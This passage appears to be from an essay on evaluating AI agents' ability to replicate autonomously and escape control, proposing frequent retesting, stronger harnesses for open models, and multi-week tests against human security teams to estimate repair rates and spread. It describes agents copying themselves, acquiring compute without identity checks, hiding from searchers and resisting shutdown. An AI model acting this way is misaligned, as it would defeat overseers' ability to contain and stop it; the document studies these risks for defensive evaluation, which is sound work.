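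*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* recommends retesting with every major release of a leading model, and its label for replication by successive copies already looks out of date. The matrix marks this ability as "theoretical", with a success rate near 0%, based on RepliBench's 2025 results. In Air and colleagues' work, copies have since made further copies on weak targets, so "partial", the matrix's label for something agents have done in part, would now be more accurate. The matrix warns that many of its labels rest on evaluations at least a year old.

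Testing once a year would be far too infrequent. Claude's success rate in Palisade's test rose from 16% to 81% between models released three months apart. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 1.8-fold in three months and tenfold in a year. Testing at every major release, and at least every three months, would catch most changes of this size.

Better harnesses are another reason to test again, because a model that fails today with a simple harness may pass next year with a better one, even if its weights haven't changed. This matters most for open models, because a company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Evaluators should therefore try the strongest available harness before an open model is released, and repeat the test when a much better harness appears.

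### Steps that need tests of their own

Games provide little evidence about whether an agent can earn money, pass identity checks, find suitable machines or hide from people who are looking for it. Evaluators should test each of these abilities separately and then several in sequence, because an agent may use up its money or attract attention at one step and fail the next as a result. Identity checks protect only against agents that rent their machines, so evaluators should also test whether the agent can get computing power without passing one.

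The largest omission is opposition to the agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process regularly shuts down some of the agent's services to reclaim resources, to see whether the agent copies itself in response. This is closer to real conditions than a network that nobody defends, but an automated process follows a rule that the agent might learn, much as the Gemini team learned the dragon's habits. According to the threat matrix, nobody has yet tested agents' resistance to shutdown against layered defences with people actively responding.

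A better test would run for several weeks on an isolated network, with simulated bills, a limited starting budget for the agent and a human security team free to change its methods. Evaluators could introduce setbacks, such as a lost password, a false entry in the agent's notes or the sudden loss of half its machines, and measure how often the agent recovers. That would give an estimate of *r*, the share of errors repaired, when repair is difficult.

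The same test could estimate *R* by recording how long each copy lasts and how many working successors it creates. Evaluators should count only successors that can do the whole job again, since a copy that answers one question and then runs out of money adds nothing to growth. They should also report how *R* changes when defenders respond within an hour, a day or a week. If *R* stays below one only when defenders respond within an hour, most companies would be far too slow to contain the spread, since the median time to detect an intrusion is ten days.
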